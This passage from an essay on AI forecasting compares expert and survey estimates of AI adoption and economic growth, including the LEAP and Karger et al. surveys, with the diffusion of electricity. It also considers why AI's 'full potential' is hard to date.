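The stages also depend on each other. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* explains that the early ones can advance only with feedback from the later ones. It gives the example of Waymo's self-driving cars, whose development goes back 20 years. A company has to learn some things about driving on real roads, but it can't put unsafe cars there to learn faster.

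In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor say they expect AI's effects to be gradual even if its abilities grow rapidly. They stress that they don't expect those abilities to stop improving, so a new benchmark record is no evidence against their view. Slow adoption would support it, and they point out that almost a year after OpenAI released "thinking" models in ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users used one on any given day.

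That example partly weakens their argument. Use of these models rose dramatically once GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically, so a change in the product removed much of the barrier almost at once. Their medical example is stronger. Most American doctors reported using AI, but this included having it transcribe dictated notes. The share who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024.

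Radiology is harder to interpret. In 2016, the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. Projections still show the profession growing for decades, and Narayanan says no known ability in which radiologists beat AI seems to explain this. He suggests that a job may be more than a bundle of tasks. If so, radiologists may have kept their jobs because AI can't yet do the whole job, rather than because hospitals are slow to adopt it. The same confusion between feasibility and adoption may contribute to the late dates forecast for FAOL.

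### AI that helps with its own adoption

Scott Alexander, who blogs at Astral Codex Ten and co-wrote *AI 2027*, mainly argues that a sufficiently capable AI system, unlike an electric motor, might redesign the factory around it. A company that adopts computers needs an IT department, security experts and specialist software, and it may not want to hire all those people. AGI could do that work itself, starting the day after the company signs a contract, and even plan the training of the human employees.

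Alexander gives even odds that the diffusion gap will be under ten years, basing this on the history of the personal computer. He estimates that PCs took about 20 years to go from being invaluable for most jobs to being used in most jobs. He halves that figure because AI has so far spread faster than the PC in nearly every way he considers, including the revenue of the companies that sell it. He calls this a naive estimate.

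He sees regulation as the main source of delay, and it accounts for almost all of his probability of a gap longer than ten years. But he notes that regulators delayed even Waymo by only about five years, and he expects AI to prove itself first in jobs that need no government approval. He gives no 75% figure for the gap because he thinks other changes would make the concept of diffusion obsolete by then. His median estimate is that AI smarter than the top human geniuses in 90% of fields will arrive four years after AGI, so in most of the futures he imagines, it arrives before AGI has finished spreading.

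Reinvestment could also speed up AI's economic effect. *GATE* (2025) describes Epoch AI's economic model, in which automation raises output, and part of the extra output pays for more computing power and research, which automate more tasks. The model slows this growth by making it costly to expand capital quickly. Those costs cover building data centres and other equipment, but not the time it takes to change a law or the way a hospital works, which is what most concerns Narayanan and Kapoor.

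Narayanan and Kapoor reply that many limits on AI's effects lie outside the technology, so AI can't remove them by improving its own design. Air traffic control still relies on mid-20th-century technology, even though the drawbacks of not modernising it are obvious. They concede that they are more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself.

The history of electricity partly supports both sides. AI could probably shorten the time managers need to work out a better layout, and much office AI runs on computers that firms already own, so they have less working equipment to scrap. But AI couldn't make a legislature vote sooner. Alexander's figure of ten years therefore seems most plausible for lightly regulated office work, and least plausible for medicine or anything that requires new buildings.

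### One capability date and two delays

Suppose two economists accept the 2023 ESPAI forecast for HLMI and agree that AI will have reached its full potential when the economy has finished reorganising around it. One expects this to take ten years, the median of Alexander's estimate. The other expects 48 years, the time from the generating stations of 1881 until 1929. For simplicity, each is certain about the delay.

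| Chance | HLMI | Full potential, 10-year delay | Full potential, 48-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2027 | 2037 | 2075 |
| 50% | 2047 | 2057 | 2095 |
| 80% | 2110 | 2120 | 2158 |

Both forecasters would answer 2047 if a survey asked when HLMI had an even chance of arriving, but their dates for full potential are 38 years apart. Better evidence about when HLMI will arrive wouldn't narrow that gap. If both moved their HLMI date to 2042, as the 2024 respondents did, each would also move their date for full potential five years earlier.

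However, the second economist may be counting from too late a date. Firms won't wait until machines can do every task before they reorganise, just as factories bought motors long before electricity was cheap. Counting 48 years from the release of ChatGPT in 2022 gives 2070, only 13 years after the first economist's date. The comparison with electricity doesn't show which starting point is right.

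The two medians also cannot simply be added when both waits are uncertain. Alexander gives AGI an even chance of arriving by 2034, and adding the second median of ten years gives 2044. But either wait could be extremely long and neither can be less than zero, which pushes the combined median later. If the waits are independent and exponentially distributed, it is about 2048. Even then, by his definition, AI would be doing only half of all knowledge-work jobs.

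### How large an effect by 2040?

LEAP asks how large AI's effect on society will be by 2040, on a scale that compares AI with earlier technologies. Murphy and colleagues, including Narayanan, report that experts gave a 32% chance, and the public a 22% chance, that AI would be at least a "technology of the millennium", like the printing press or the Industrial Revolution.

This comes close to the usual meaning of transformative AI, but the question asks how large the effect will be by 2040, so the answers don't show when it will be complete. Two panelists could both choose "technology of the millennium", one because she expects the transformation to be almost over by then and the other because he expects it to be well under way.

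LEAP also has a simpler measure of adoption, the share of American work hours in which people use generative AI. The estimate for November 2024 was 4.1%, the midpoint of a range from 1.6% to 6.6%. The median expert expected 18% by 2030, and the median member of the public expected 10%.

According to Narayanan's slides, about 40% of American adults use generative AI, but only 0.5 to 3.5% of work hours involve it. He estimates that this use raises labour productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, or a quarter of a point for each 1% of work hours. At the same rate, the 18% of work hours that experts expect in 2030 would raise productivity by 4.5 points in total. That gain would be welcome, but spread over several years it would hardly amount to another Industrial Revolution. Better AI could raise productivity further by saving more time per hour of use.

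### Economists on a world of rapid progress

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) asked about economic effects in much more detail. Between October 2025 and February 2026, it surveyed economists, AI company staff, AI policy researchers, superforecasters and the American public. The survey took about eight hours on average. Experts earned $100 an hour, but only 147 of the 4,866 contacted (3%) completed it, and 121 of those met the criteria for the final sample. The economists who took part were younger and more often European than those invited, so the paper reweights their answers by experience and region.

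Respondents considered scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. These were very similar to LEAP's and also described capability rather than adoption. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. On average, economists gave the slow scenario a probability of 38.6%, the moderate scenario 47.4% and the rapid scenario 14%.

The table shows median forecasts of average annual growth in US gross domestic product (GDP) over five years. The "AI experts" group combines AI company staff and policy researchers.

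| Group | Final sample | 2025–29, overall | 2045–49, overall | 2025–29, if progress is rapid | 2045–49, if progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 69 | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 52 | 2.5% | 3.0% | 3.7% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 38 | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.7% | 4.0% |
| Public | 401 | 2.4% | 2.8% | 3.5% | 4.5% |

Growth averaged about 2.4% in the five years to 2025, so the overall forecasts are close to the recent rate. Under the economists' forecasts for the rapid scenario, the US economy would be worth $54.7 trillion in 2050 instead of $43.7 trillion, or 25% more. But the 3.5% growth they forecast in that scenario is still below the 4.06% that the United States averaged between 1951 and 1973, when there was almost no AI.

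Their TFP forecasts allow a rough comparison with electricity. If AI progress is rapid, the median economist expects TFP to grow by 2% a year in the late 2020s and 2.5% in the late 2040s. David and Wright cite TFP growth of 22% across the American private economy in the 1920s, which is also about 2% a year. So these economists expect TFP to grow roughly as fast with AI that surpasses people at most tasks as it did during the electrification of the 1920s, or slightly faster.

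In the rapid scenario, the median economist also forecasts that 55% of adults will be in the labour force (working or looking for work) in 2050, down from 62% in early 2026. Karger and colleagues attribute about half of the fall, or around 10 million jobs, to AI. On this forecast, the economy would still be far from replacing all human labour twenty years after machines became better than people at most tasks.

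The medians leave out a lot of uncertainty. When the researchers pooled the economists' full distributions for 2050 under rapid progress, the probability of a participation rate below 45% was about one in seven. Estimates from economic models vary even more. In the literature that Karger and colleagues review, the economist Daron Acemoglu calculates that AI would add about 0.07 percentage points a year to TFP growth in the near term. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu give roughly even odds of explosive growth by 2100 if AI can broadly replace human labour.

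Economists most often cited slow and uneven adoption to explain why such capable AI would raise growth so little. Many compared AI with electricity, cars or personal computers, which took decades to affect productivity. Because many of their forecasts rely on David's comparison, they aren't independent support for it. If AI can organise its own adoption, the comparison fails, and so do the forecasts that rely on it.

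The study does support the point about the two economists who agree on 2047. Karger and colleagues separated disagreement about how fast AI will progress from disagreement about its economic effects, and found that the second accounted for most of the experts' disagreement about long-run outcomes. A more precise date for HLMI, or for LEAP's AGI, would therefore not resolve most of that disagreement.

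### Why there may be no final year

Like LEAP, Karger and colleagues ask about fixed years, so their forecasts don't show when the economic effect would be complete. A forecast of 3.5% growth in the late 2040s could mean that a boom is just beginning or that it is nearly over.

For some inventions, a survey could ask for the year when the economic effect will be complete. A better light bulb raises productivity growth while people are switching to it. Once nearly everyone has one, output stays higher, but the bulb no longer adds to growth. A researcher could reasonably date the completed effect to the year when, for instance, 95% of homes had switched.

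General-purpose technologies such as electricity don't fill up a market in this way, because people keep inventing new uses for them. Electricity supplied nearly 80% of factory power by 1929, but David and Wright think the surge of the 1920s helped launch a period of high growth that lasted into the 1970s. Computers, which also need electricity, came later still. AI's full potential could be even harder to date if AI speeds up research, since each new discovery might create more uses for it.

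Narayanan and Kapoor describe a world in which AI is far more advanced than now, but they decline to say what will follow it. They compare themselves to someone at the start of the Industrial Revolution, who could usefully have prepared for an industrial world but couldn't have predicted electricity or computers. Alexander also stops forecasting, but at a much earlier point, when he refuses to give a 75% date for the diffusion gap.

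A survey could define AI's full potential as reached in the first decade when AI adds almost nothing to productivity growth. But this could also happen during a temporary lull. An economist who applied this test to electricity in 1910 would have seen slow productivity growth in factories and might have concluded that electricity's main effects were over, about ten years before factory productivity surged.

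Researchers can still ask for the date of a particular stage of adoption, such as the year when people use AI in half of all American work hours. LEAP already collects forecasts of that share for fixed dates, so it could easily ask when the share will reach half.
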